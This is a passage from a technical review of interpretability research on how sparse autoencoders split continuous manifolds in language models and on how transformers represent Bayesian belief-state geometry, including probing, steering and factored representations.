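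The team generated data from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and line segments, in 128 dimensions. Each data point was the sum of points from four shapes. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 latents on this data, allowing between 3 and 25 active latents per input. To measure how well an autoencoder captured a shape, they picked the few latents that best matched the shape's subspace and checked how much of the shape those latents reconstructed.

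The dictionary captured the shapes best with about 4 active latents. The shapes shattered with fewer and became diluted with many more. But the optimum depends on the measure. Groups of latents, sorted by activity pattern, matched the true shapes most clearly at about 8 to 16 active latents. That range fits a simple count of dimensions better, because the eight kinds of shape need 2.6 dimensions on average, so spanning four of them takes about ten directions.

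The researchers then trained five types of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and examined how they represented temperatures, ages, colours, years and other continuous quantities. Reconstruction kept improving long after the number of latents had passed the number of dimensions, which is a sign of dilution. For years, some latents followed the last digit and were active once every ten years, while others followed the decade. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, Goodfire's summary of its work, gives an example from the temperature curve, where a latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" is active at one end and a latent labelled as representing extreme heat is active at the other. Both labels are reasonable, but neither refers to a temperature scale.

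Dilution may also explain some of the disagreement between dictionaries. When Bhalla and colleagues compared autoencoders of different designs, the directions matched poorly, but the codes for points on a single manifold matched strongly. Different dictionaries may therefore divide the same object in different ways, as the artificial plane of Gerasimov and colleagues had suggested.

The line-break study seems to suggest the opposite, because dictionaries of different sizes divided the count curve in much the same way. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the start of the line anchors the first latent. If so, latents should be more consistent on curves with ends than on closed loops, which would be fairly easy to test.

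### Finding manifolds from patterns of activity

If several latents share a manifold, researchers can try to find them without knowing the manifold in advance. Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle by grouping latents with similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues later grouped latents that are active together instead, because latents that capture a subspace may be almost perpendicular.

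Simple counts of joint activity can mislead, since two latents may be active together only because both tend to accompany a third. The team therefore fitted an Ising model, which physicists originally used for magnets. It codes each latent as s = +1 when active and −1 when not, and gives each pattern of activity the probability

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ_(i<j) J_ij s_i s_j + Σ_i h_i s_i)

The number h_i accounts for how often latent i is active overall. J_ij measures how strongly latents i and j depend on each other after the model accounts for all the others. Capture produces positive values of J within a group, shattering produces negative ones, and dilution produces a mixture. The pipeline groups latents by the absolute value of J, then checks that each group's codes span only a few dimensions.

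This method recovered temperature, colour and political bias as separate groups when applied to a dictionary of 32,768 latents for Llama. It also found a manifold nobody had been looking for, which represents how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is.

There is less evidence that the Ising model is the right tool. Bhalla and colleagues compared methods on only nine latents from three known manifolds, and a simpler measure of joint activity separated them about as well. The Ising model's results also don't show whether two latents depend on each other because they share a manifold or because their concepts are directly related in the text. The team calls this kind of grouping a workaround until better dictionaries exist.

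### What each design presupposes

Dictionaries may fragment manifolds because of how their encoders work. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, argue that every type of autoencoder presupposes something about how a network arranges its concepts, and will miss concepts that the network arranges differently. They worked out these assumptions from the region of activation space in which each latent can be active. They also designed an alternative, SpaDE, whose latents respond to how close an activation is to a learned point:

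| Design | Where a latent is active | Assumption about concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and JumpReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | A flat boundary separates each concept from the others |
| TopK | Within a range of angles | Concepts differ in direction, and all have the same number of dimensions |
| SpaDE | Near a learned point | Concepts are some distance apart |

In one test, the team placed clusters of points in a plane so that a straight line could separate only some of them from the rest. They scored how well the best latents identified each cluster, with 1 as a perfect score. ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on a separable cluster but no more than 0.5 on an inseparable one, while SpaDE scored 1 on both. In another test, five clusters had between 6 and 126 dimensions. A TopK autoencoder explained 80% of the variation within a cluster only if k, its number of active latents, was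 greater than the cluster's number of dimensions. A single k therefore can't suit both a two-dimensional circle of weekdays and a six-dimensional curve of counts.

Hindupur and colleagues tested SpaDE on concepts that exclude each other, but an activation in a language model is usually a sum of several concepts. In that case, each point SpaDE learns stands for a whole combination, like the "red cube" entry in the dictionary of objects. Bhalla and colleagues proved that such points cannot lie close to the separate manifolds that make up the sum. On Llama, they found that SpaDE explained about 62% of the variation, compared with more than 85% for the dictionaries in their main analysis.

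### Dictionaries of subspaces

Another option is to build the dictionary from small subspaces, as in the sum that Engels and colleagues proposed. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, call such dictionaries block-sparse featurizers. An activation becomes

x ≈ Σ_g z_g D_g

where D_g is a block of b directions and z_g is a list of b coordinates. The encoder keeps the few blocks with the longest z_g and sets the others to zero. The length of z_g shows how strongly a concept is present, and its coordinates show where on the manifold the activation lies. The coordinates can be negative, so a block of two directions can hold a whole circle.

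On artificial sums of manifolds, the best single block for each shape rebuilt 93% to 97% of its variation, while the best single latent of an ordinary autoencoder rebuilt about 53%. The comparison gives blocks an advantage, because one latent can never rebuild a circle.

Fel and colleagues therefore also compared how many bits each dictionary needs to describe an activation. Grouping directions into blocks reduces the bits needed to record which ones are active. Choosing five active blocks from 100, each with two directions, allows about 75 million combinations, which takes 26 bits to specify. Choosing ten active directions freely from the same 200 takes 54 bits. For DINOv3, a large vision model, blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions. When each block could use up to 16 dimensions, the average block used only about three.

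They also returned to the curve detectors in InceptionV1. A single block was active for curves of every orientation. Within the block, orientation went around one circle once, a second twice and a third three times. These circles accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variation, respectively. This is the same kind of arrangement as the three circles for character counts.

Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, tested the method under nearly ideal conditions. Their artificial data contained 128 features, half of them straight and half curved, with four active at a time. They gave the dictionary 256 blocks of three dimensions and had it use exactly four per input. The best block for each feature reconstructed 77% of its variation on average, compared with 36% for the best latent of an ordinary autoencoder. Grouping the autoencoder's latents afterwards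 raised its figure to as much as 65%.

Some manifolds still split, usually across two nearly perpendicular blocks. Which ones split depended on the random seed, and each ended up in a single block in at least one of ten runs. Blocks also merged features, with up to three straight ones sharing one three-dimensional block. The researchers tried to prevent merging by offering blocks of one, two and three dimensions, but training failed to match the blocks to the right features, even though a correct match would have had a lower loss.

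A new rule that stops overlapping blocks from being active on the same input raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77% to 90%. But on real vision models, most features were still split among several blocks.

### Steering along the curve

If a model's concepts lie on curves, steering in a straight line should take activations through places where they don't normally occur. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 8B with questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages (*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, 2026). They averaged the layer 28 activations for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then moved activations from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line.

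Steering from Monday to Thursday along the curve made Tuesday and then Wednesday the most likely answer on the way. Steering in a straight line tended to make the probability jump between days that are not neighbours. This is because, on a regular heptagon with a day at each corner, two thirds of the arc from Monday to Thursday is closest in angle to Tuesday or Wednesday, but only 29% of the straight line is. The middle of the line is also 0.22 of the radius from the centre, where the signal for any day is weak.

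To put numbers on this, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve through the model's normal output probabilities and added up how far the steered outputs strayed from it. They also ran the test in reverse, searching for activations that would move the outputs along their normal curve. They then measured how closely the resulting path followed the activation curve, with 1 as a perfect fit:

| Task | Straying, steering along the curve | Straying, straight line | Reverse test, fit of path found | Reverse test, fit of straight line |
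|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

Steering along the curve kept outputs 2.8 times closer to normal on average. The reverse test is more interesting because the search used no information about the activation curve, except that it was restricted to 32 of the dimensions used to fit that curve. The result for ages is much weaker than the others.

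The method also worked on a surface. The team assigned arbitrary words to the points of a 5 × 5 grid and showed the model a random walk between neighbouring points. They could steer the model's position on the grid horizontally while leaving its vertical position almost unchanged, and vice versa.

These effects are large, but the comparison is uneven. The curve passes through the average activation for every answer on the way, while the straight line uses only the two ends. A path of short straight segments from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday would be a fairer comparison. Bhalla and colleagues used such paths in the same model, at layer 19, and also saw smooth changes in the output. The results therefore show that visiting the values in order helps, but not that the model uses the smooth curve between them. Layer 28 is also close to the end of this 32-layer model, where we expect activations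 to resemble outputs.

### Where one manifold ends

Bhalla and colleagues conclude that the basic units of interpretability should include geometric objects as well as single directions. The line-break study is the best case for this. A rotation of the count curve describes what an attention head does at every line width. After finding one such head, Gurnee and colleagues correctly predicted others, which a list of latents would not have led them to expect.

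To use manifolds as units, though, researchers must decide where one ends and the next begins, which can be hard, as it is for character count and line width. The count can never exceed the width, so the two are not statistically independent, and the test that Engels and colleagues used would treat them as a single feature. Yet Haiku represents the width at line breaks and the count at every token, and combines them in particular heads. That is a good reason to treat them as two manifolds, but it comes from studying the mechanism, not the shape of the data. The separation is also incomplete, because some of the count latents depend on the width.

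The blocks in block-sparse featurizers still split and merge manifolds, and each block specifies only a subspace. A circle, a filled disk and a pair of crossed lines can all lie in the same plane, so someone has to look at the points in the block to identify the shape.

Gurnee and Wurgaft's teams both drew their curves through average activations, so the curves depend on how the activations were labeled. A token in English text is about four characters long, so sorting Haiku's activations by the number of tokens in the line would probably have produced a smooth curve too. Only tests that vary one quantity while holding the other fixed can show which one the model tracks. Averaging also hides the variation among individual activations. Probes for the character count were typically off by about five characters, so a single activation determines the count less precisely than the curve suggests.

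Some concepts may not form manifolds. Bhalla and colleagues examined a collection that includes countries, which they describe as a hierarchical tree. They admit that their use of the word "manifold" is "partly hope".

For now, a curve is most convincing as a unit when it explains an operation the model performs, as the count curve does. The case would be stronger if a theory predicted the curve's shape before researchers looked at the activations, as trigonometry does for modular addition.

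## A three-state process and the belief states it produces in a transformer

Researchers found the weekday circle and the character-count curve in activations first and explained them afterwards. If a network is trained on sequences from a known random process, researchers can instead predict a shape before looking for it in the activations. The process determines what an ideal predictor would believe after every possible context, and these beliefs form the shape. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) predicted a fractal for one small transformer and found it with a linear probe.

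### Updating a belief

A hidden Markov model (HMM) moves between states that an observer can't see and emits a visible token at each step. Shai and colleagues introduce HMMs with a process that emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats, producing strings such as 010011010. We can name its three hidden states "0 next", "1 next" and "random next", after what comes next.

Each token has its own transition matrix, T⁽⁰⁾ or T⁽¹⁾. The entry in row i and column j is the probability that a process in state i emits that token and moves to state j. In the table, the three numbers in each row refer to moves to "0 next", "1 next" and "random next", in that order:

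| Current state | Row of T⁽⁰⁾ | Row of T⁽¹⁾ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 next | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 next | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| random next | 1/2, 0, 0 | 1/2, 0, 0 |

An observer who knows these matrices but not the current state can hold a belief b, which lists the probability of each state. When token z arrives, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′ = bT⁽ᶻ⁾ / (sum of the entries of bT⁽ᶻ⁾)

The sum is the probability that the observer had given to token z. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

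Suppose the observer starts with a probability of 1/3 for each state and sees a 1. The product bT⁽¹⁾ is (1/6, 0, 1/3), and dividing it by its sum, 1/2, gives the new belief (1/3, 0, 2/3). "Random next" is now twice as likely as "0 next", because the fixed 1 always produces a 1 and the random bit does so only half the time. If the second token is also a 1, that token must be the random bit, so "0 next" is certain.

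Continuing in this way produces only seven beliefs:

| Shortest contexts | 0 next | 1 next | random next | Probability that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 00, 100 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 01, 101 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The observer knows the state after at most three tokens and never loses track of it. If the seven beliefs are drawn as points in a triangle whose corners represent certainty, one lies at the centre, three at the corners and three on the edges. This arrangement is the belief geometry of the process.

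Belief states contain more information than next-token predictions do. Three of the beliefs give the next token the same probabilities, 1/2 and 1/2, but give different probabilities for the token after that. If the next token is a 0, an observer who was certain of "random next" expects another 0, one who had seen 10 is certain of a 1, and one who had seen nothing gives a 1 a probability of 2/3.

### A fractal in a triangle

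The process in the main experiment, called Mess3, also has three hidden states, and it emits the tokens A, B and C. At each step it moves to each of the other two states with probability x and otherwise stays where it is. It then emits the token that matches its new state with probability α, or either of the other tokens with probability (1 − α)/2 each. Shai and colleagues used x = 0.05 and α = 0.85, so the state usually persists and the tokens usually reveal it. Each entry in a token's matrix is the probability of the move times the probability that the new state emits that token. For T⁽ᴬ⁾, this gives:

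| Current state | Move to A | Move to B | Move to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 × 0.85 | 0.05 × 0.075 | 0.05 × 0.075 |
| B | 0.05 × 0.85 | 0.9 × 0.075 | 0.05 × 0.075 |
| C | 0.05 × 0.85 | 0.05 × 0.075 | 0.9 × 0.075 |

An observer who starts with equal probabilities for the three states and sees a single A reaches the belief (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). A second A raises the first entry to 0.975. The sequence AB gives (0.355, 0.593, 0.052), and BA gives (0.593, 0.355, 0.052). Because any token can come from any state, the observer never becomes certain, and new contexts keep producing new beliefs.

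These beliefs form a fractal because each token maps the whole triangle of possible beliefs into a smaller triangle near that token's corner. Repeating this with each new token creates three smaller copies inside each copy, and so on.

A reader of Shai's 2024 blog post about the experiment suspected that the fractal was mostly an artefact of how the researchers had plotted the data. Shai replied that they had chosen Mess3 because its belief states form a fractal, which the network was unlikely to match by accident, and that the plot came directly from a linear projection of the network's activations.

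### Finding the fractal in the residual stream

The transformer had four layers with one attention head each, a 64-dimensional residual stream and a context of ten tokens. It was trained on a million batches of 64 sequences and received only tokens as input, not the hidden states or the matrices.

Shai and colleagues then ran every possible context through the network. There are about 88,600 contexts of up to ten tokens, and the update rule gives the correct belief b for each. They used ordinary linear regression to find the matrix W and vector c that best predict these beliefs from the final residual-stream activations a:

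b ≈ Wa + c

The predicted points reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of 0.0004, or a typical error of about 0.02. The regression has only 195 parameters, too few to fit tens of thousands of points individually.

The team ran three controls:

- They repeated the regression at several points during training. The fractal emerged gradually, and the error fell as the network's predictions improved.
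- They fitted the regression to 20% of the contexts and tested it on the other 80%. The error was similar.
- They kept the same set of beliefs but assigned them to the wrong contexts. The regression then mapped every activation to the centre of the triangle.

These controls show that the fit depends on pairing each context with its correct beliefs. They do not separate beliefs from next-token predictions, because in Mess3 each determines the other. At the settings Shai and colleagues used, the probability that the next token is an A is 0.114 + 0.659b_A, where b_A is the believed probability of state A. A linear probe that can recover the next-token probabilities can therefore recover the beliefs.

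### Beliefs that share a prediction

To separate belief states from next-token probabilities, Shai and colleagues used a process that emits two random bits and then their exclusive-or, which is 1 if exactly one of the two bits is 1. The process has five hidden states and 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token probabilities.

The regression failed on each individual layer of a transformer trained on this process, including the final one, but succeeded when the team concatenated the activations from all layers. Distances between the correct beliefs explained 95% of the variation in distances between the recovered beliefs, while distances between the correct next-token probabilities explained only 31%. The network's activations thus distinguish contexts that have the same next-token prediction.

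The final layer can discard these distinctions because it only has to supply the next-token prediction. Shai and colleagues argue that a network trained to predict one token still has to represent them somewhere, because two beliefs with the same prediction now may require different predictions later, and a model that discards the difference will eventually make worse predictions. For recurrent networks, which store all their information about earlier tokens in one activation, an older theorem shows that the best possible predictor must retain all the information about the past that helps to predict any part of the future. The theorem comes from computational mechanics, a theory that grew out of research on the limits of prediction in chaotic systems.

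A transformer has another option, because later positions can look back at the earlier tokens. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) gives a general definition that makes the problem clear. A summary b of a context is a belief state if, for every bounded function f of the future tokens,

E[f(future) | b] = E[f(future) | context]

The complete list of tokens trivially passes this test, so a transformer could keep everything it needs in the activations of earlier positions without computing a compact belief. Shai and colleagues therefore present the claim that transformers must hold the belief state across the layers at each position as a hypothesis supported by their results, not a theorem.

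Trained networks represent the beliefs linearly, but this is an empirical finding, and nothing requires the representation to be linear. Rick Goldstein constructed a transformer by hand that solves the exclusive-or task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

### How attention approximates the update

Bayesian updating is recurrent, since each belief depends on the one before, but attention processes all positions at once. In the first layer, the vector that a head copies from an earlier token depends only on that token and its position, so the tokens in between don't affect it.

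Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out the belief that a predictor would reach under this restriction. The predictor starts from the average probabilities π, which are 1/3 each in Mess3, and adds a separate correction for every token:

r = π + Σ_s [P(current state | token at position s) − π]

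For Mess3, this takes a simple form. With no new token to learn from, one step of the process changes the probability of a state from p to (1 − 2x)p + x(1 − p) = (1 − 3x)p + x, which brings it closer to 1/3 by a factor of 1 − 3x. A token n places back therefore contributes

(1 − 3x)ⁿ v

where v is the correction that the token would have made when it first appeared. For an A, v is (α, β, β) − π, with β = (1 − α)/2.

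We can compare the two kinds of updating at x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, where each step back reduces a token's influence to 55%:

| Context | Full Bayesian belief | Constrained belief |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 |
| AA | 0.73, 0.13, 0.13 | 0.75, 0.13, 0.13 |
| AB | 0.32, 0.51, 0.17 | 0.35, 0.53, 0.13 |
| A repeated many times | 0.82, 0.09, 0.09 | 0.93, 0.04, 0.04 |

The constrained version is exact for one token and close for two, but it becomes overconfident when A repeats because it counts each A independently of the others.

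If attention performs this sum, the theory predicts that attention to a given token should shrink by a factor of 1 − 3x with each later position, whatever the tokens are. The vectors the head copies should point in three directions, one for each token, towards the corners of a triangle. The activations between attention and the MLP should form a different fractal from the final one.

Piotrowski and colleagues tested these predictions on single-layer transformers, training a separate model for each combination of x and α. They plotted the activations along their axes of greatest variation, a method that uses no information about beliefs. In the example with x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, three axes held about 98% of the variation before and after the MLP. The attention pattern, the three directions and the intermediate fractal closely matched the theory. The MLP then stretched and compressed the intermediate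 fractal into the correct belief geometry.

The theory also predicts that a single attention head is not enough when x is greater than 1/3, because the factor 1 − 3x is then negative. At x = 0.5, for example, the process never stays in the same state, so evidence for state A one step ago counts against A now, while the same evidence two steps ago counts in its favour. Attention weights can't be negative, so a single head can't reproduce this alternation. Models with one head did perform worse and formed an incomplete version of the geometry. Adding a second head, which copied vectors in the opposite direction, fixed both problems. This is some of the best evidence for the account, since probe results alone would give no reason to expect that models need a second head exactly when x exceeds 1/3.

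Simplex, the organisation that Shai and Riechers founded, says that the theory works well for the intermediate activations, "though not perfectly". It fits best when α is between 0.2 and 0.6 and gets gradually worse outside that range. One reason may be that a sum of separate corrections can fall outside the triangle. At the original settings of x = 0.05 and α = 0.85, the constrained "probability" of state A after AA is already 1.29. The theory also predicts the wrong sign for the embeddings at the first two positions, and Piotrowski and colleagues don't know why. They also have no equation for what the MLP does.

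The equation can't explain the exclusive-or process at all. Once another token has arrived, a single earlier bit gives no information about the current hidden state, although combinations of bits do. The separate corrections for all earlier tokens are therefore zero. A transformer that predicts this process well must combine tokens in some other way, probably using its later layers.

### Beliefs or recent tokens

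A probe can succeed even if the network hasn't learned the belief as a separate quantity, because the belief is a function of the tokens, and networks with random weights still preserve some information about them.

In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) tested how much this matters by training two-layer transformers on HMMs with four hidden states and six tokens. Linear probes explained between 78% and 93% of the variation in the correct beliefs, depending on how clearly the tokens revealed the state. But probes on untrained copies of the networks did about as well. Probes given only the last four tokens also did about as well, and did clearly better when the tokens revealed less about the state. In this setting, a good probe score is not evidence that training created a representation of beliefs.

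The result shows that an untrained network and a short token history are necessary baselines, though it does not carry over directly to Mess3, where the fit improved during training. The shuffled beliefs in Shai and colleagues' control can't replace these baselines, because shuffling also breaks their connection with recent tokens.

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, trained a transformer with one layer and one head on a three-state HMM and described it without referring to beliefs. Its attention concentrated on a few recent tokens, and its output weights were very close to those of the best linear predictor based on the last eight tokens. Looking further back than about six tokens made little difference.

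In both this account and that of Piotrowski and colleagues, attention adds up separate contributions from earlier tokens, with older tokens mattering less. The accounts differ on whether the network then computes beliefs. If it does, two contexts with the same belief should produce similar activations even if their recent tokens differ, whereas a plain record of recent tokens would give them different activations. The 0-1-random process would allow a clean test, since 00 and 100 lead to exactly the same belief, as do 01 and 101.

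### A good probe that steers nothing

Even a belief created by training may not affect the output. Shai and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested whether their network uses the beliefs for Bayesian updating. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, later intervened on the same trained network and found that the best probe was useless for steering it.

They first fitted an ordinary regression to the activations after the final normalisation step. They then used its directions to move the activation from one belief to another and checked whether the next-token probabilities changed as the new belief implied. The targets were 496 beliefs spread evenly over the triangle. For comparison, they fitted a ridge regression, which penalises large weights, and used a third method that learns its directions from the results of interventions:

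| Method | Error in decoded beliefs | Error in outputs after steering | Variance of activations along its directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 |
| Learned from interventions | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 |

The ordinary probe decoded beliefs about 40 times more accurately than the ridge probe, but steering with it had almost no effect. Its directions were also nearly perpendicular to those learned from interventions.

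The formula for the probe's weights explains how this can happen. Along each main axis of variation in the activations, the weight is

w = covariance with the belief / (variance along the axis + λ/n)

where λ is the strength of the penalty, zero for ordinary regression, and n is the number of examples. Suppose one axis has a variance of 5 and a covariance of 1 with the belief, while another has a variance of only 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. Ordinary regression gives them weights of 0.2 and 10, so the quiet axis dominates the probe. Moving the activation by just 0.05 along that axis changes the reading by 0.5, but the rest of the network may not respond to so small a change. With λ/n = 0.01, the weights are 0.2 and 0.1, and the probe mostly follows the louder axis.

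In the Mess3 network, one axis with almost no variance accounted for over 91% of the ordinary probe's squared weight. This axis may be a by-product of normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the entries and so leaves one direction with no variation. But the probe's problem extends beyond this axis, because Emneby and colleagues also searched the seven axes that held over 99.9% of its squared weight and found no combination of them that affected the output.

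Testing a probe on new contexts doesn't reveal the problem. When Emneby and colleagues held back a fifth of the data, the ordinary probe still decoded beliefs about ten times more accurately than the ridge probe, but it still failed to steer the network. Shai and colleagues' cross-validation therefore couldn't have detected the failure. The plots of the network's axes of greatest variation are more reassuring, because directions with so little variance wouldn't show up in them.

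The ridge probe's success is partly due to the choice of λ, since Emneby and colleagues chose the value that gave the best steering. But they fitted each candidate probe only to decode beliefs, and the one they chose was fairly close to the directions learned from interventions.

The directions that do steer the network give a visibly distorted triangle, probably because the final layer has to supply the logarithms of the next-token probabilities, which are a nonlinear function of the beliefs. If so, the part of the activation that affects the output represents the beliefs less exactly than the nearly perfect fractal from ordinary regression suggests.

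### What the network uses a belief for

Steering at the final layer of a Mess3 network can't show that the network uses beliefs in its computation. The beliefs and the next-token probabilities determine each other, and the final layer serves only to produce those probabilities, so any directions that control the output will also seem to control the belief. A stronger test would use a process like the exclusive-or one, where different beliefs can give the same next-token prediction, and would make an edit that changes only later predictions.

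Researchers can also intervene without a probe. Abdullah X sorted activations into four clusters and swapped activations between contexts. Swaps between clusters changed the output much more than swaps within a cluster when the tokens clearly revealed the hidden state, but the difference almost disappeared when the tokens revealed little about it. This is better evidence than a probe score that the model uses the information in its activations, and the swapped activations all occur naturally. But the clusters stand for four separate states, so the test provides little evidence about the geometry of the beliefs between them.

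Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, show that a network can represent part of a belief and use it for one output but not another. They trained transformers to predict tokens from HMMs that combine two variables, then trained the same transformers to choose actions for which only the first variable matters. To measure use of the second variable, they compared pairs of contexts with the same evidence about the first variable but different evidence about the second.

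In one experiment, the further training used labelled examples that ignored the second variable. Afterwards, a probe was still 98% as good at recovering the part of the belief about this variable that affects the next token. The model's next-token predictions also still depended on the variable, but its choice of action responded to it only 15% as strongly as before. A claim that a network uses a belief therefore has to specify which output the network uses it for.

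## How belief states split into parts when data has several sources

The Mess3 network learned from one process with three hidden states. Ordinary text depends on many hidden variables at once, such as the topic, the grammar of the current sentence and the writer's opinions, and an ideal predictor would need beliefs about all of them. A network that stored a probability for every combination would soon run out of dimensions. Belief states are therefore a plausible unit for large models only if they split into smaller parts. Simplex published two studies of this in 2026, one in which several hidden processes run at the same time and one in which a single source, chosen at random, produces the whole sequence.

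### Joint and factored beliefs

Suppose two hidden processes run side by side, and each is either on or off. An observer thinks the first is on with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.6. If the two are independent, multiplying gives the probability of each combination:

| | Second on | Second off |
|---|---|---|
| First on | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| First off | 0.12 | 0.08 |

A joint representation stores this whole table, which takes three dimensions because the four entries add up to 1. A factored representation stores only 0.8 and 0.6, each in its own dimension, and we can recover the table by multiplying.

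This fails if the two beliefs are correlated. A table with 0.6 and 0.2 in the first row and 0 and 0.2 in the second also gives 0.8 and 0.6, but in this table the second process is never on without the first. The factored representation is the same for both tables.

A joint representation is like a dictionary of objects, with an entry for "red cube", while a factored one is like a dictionary of attributes, with colour and shape as separate factors. For N processes with three states each, the joint representation needs 3ᴺ − 1 dimensions and the factored one needs 2N, so the difference grows quickly with N.

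Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, prove that factoring loses nothing if the processes are conditionally independent. This means that each token's transition matrix splits into a separate matrix for each process. If b₁(i) and b₂(j) are the beliefs that the first process is in state i and the second in state j, the numerator of the Bayesian update for the new states i′ and j′ is

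Σ_i Σ_j b₁(i) b₂(j) T₁(i, i′) T₂(j, j′) = [Σ_i b₁(i) T₁(i, i′)] × [Σ_j b₂(j) T₂(j, j′)]

The right-hand side is again one number for the first process times one for the second. So a table that starts as a product stays a product after every token, and the observer can update each belief separately.

The processes may still influence each other. For example, one process's output may determine which rules the next one follows. The observer sees that output, so it knows which rules to use in each update.

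### Five processes behind one token

Shai and colleagues ran five processes in parallel to find out which representation transformers learn. Three were versions of Mess3 and two were Bloch Walks. No HMM with finitely many states can generate a Bloch Walk, although a single quantum bit of memory is enough to simulate one. The beliefs for a Bloch Walk vary in two dimensions, as they do for Mess3, but they lie in a disk instead of a triangle.

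At every step, each of the five processes emitted a sub-token, and the network received a single integer that stood for the combination. There were 3³ × 4² = 432 such integers, plus a start-of-sequence marker. The integers didn't show which sub-tokens they stood for, or even that they stood for a combination. The factored representation needs 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, while the joint one needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242.

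The main transformer had four layers and a residual stream of 120 dimensions. Linear regression recovered the belief geometry of all five processes from its activations, but either representation would allow this. The team therefore counted the dimensions that held 95% of the variation in the activations, and found that the number fell from about 100 at the start of training to 11 at the end. A joint representation would have needed about 135.

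A network with 120 dimensions can't hold a joint representation that needs 135, so this result alone doesn't show that transformers favour factoring. The more important test used a residual stream of 480 dimensions, which could easily hold the joint representation, and that network still factored. Networks trained on longer sequences did too.

The team then looked for each process's subspace. They varied the sub-tokens of one process while holding the other four sequences fixed, subtracted the average activation and found the main axes of the remaining variation. The dimensions of the five subspaces added up to 14, while the data from all five processes together filled 12, so the subspaces shared few directions. The two Bloch Walks needed four dimensions each, which is more than the theory predicts.

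Adding up dimensions can't show that subspaces are perpendicular, since two lines at 45 degrees also span two dimensions. To test whether they were perpendicular, the team used a score based on the angles between subspaces, which is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if one contains the other. Over training, the score dropped sharply for all ten pairs of processes, but only for the first two axes of each process, where the beliefs should lie according to the theory.

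The splitting starts before the first layer. The trained embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors, used only about 12 dimensions, the number needed to encode each source's sub-token separately: two for each source with three possible sub-tokens and three for each source with four. Different axes sorted the 432 tokens by different sub-tokens. None of this structure was present before training, so the network must have inferred it from the order in which tokens appeared.

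The team repeated the experiment with a chain of processes, in which a sub-token from one process selected the rules for the next. The processes were correlated but still conditionally independent, and the network again used about 10 dimensions.

Part of these results has a simpler explanation. The probability of a token here is the product of five sub-token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum of five terms. A transformer's final step computes such logarithms, up to a shared constant, as a linear function of the activation. A factored activation therefore makes the output easier to compute, whatever the network does earlier, and the main measurements come from the end of the last layer. Each belief also corresponds to exactly one set of probabilities for the next sub-token, as in the original Mess3 experiment, so the network may be factoring its predictions rather than its beliefs. The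 embedding shows that the splitting isn't confined to the output, but the parts there correspond to sub-tokens, not beliefs.

### When factoring costs accuracy

Shai and colleagues make a stronger claim, the factored world hypothesis, that transformers are biased towards factored representations even when a higher-dimensional one would be more accurate. To test this, they added noise by replacing each token with a random one with probability ε.

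Noise of this kind ties the processes together because it affects all the sub-tokens at once. Suppose two processes are each on or off with equal probability, and a token normally reveals both states. Half the time, however, one of the four possible tokens, chosen at random, takes its place. If the observer sees the token for "both on", there is a 50% chance that it is genuine and a 50% chance that it says nothing about either process. The observer should then believe that each process is on with probability 0.75, but multiplying these two beliefs gives the wrong table:

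| Combination | Correct probability | Product of separate beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Both on | 0.625 | 0.5625 |
| Only the first on | 0.125 | 0.1875 |
| Only the second on | 0.125 | 0.1875 |
| Both off | 0.125 | 0.0625 |

The factored representation halves the probability that both are off because it cannot encode that the two pieces of evidence are either both reliable or both uninformative.

The team trained networks at eight noise levels from 0 to 0.5. At every level, the activations collapsed to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. At noise levels up to 0.05, they stayed close to 10 dimensions. At higher levels, they slowly spread into more dimensions as the network learned the correlations and its loss fell. Even in the noisiest runs, the final distribution of variance was closer to the factored prediction than to the joint one.

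These runs are good evidence that networks learn factored solutions first, even when those solutions are less accurate. It is less clear whether networks are biased towards factoring. In the example above, the separate beliefs already approximate the correct table, and the correlation is a smaller correction. A network without this bias might show the same pattern if it learned the most useful information first.

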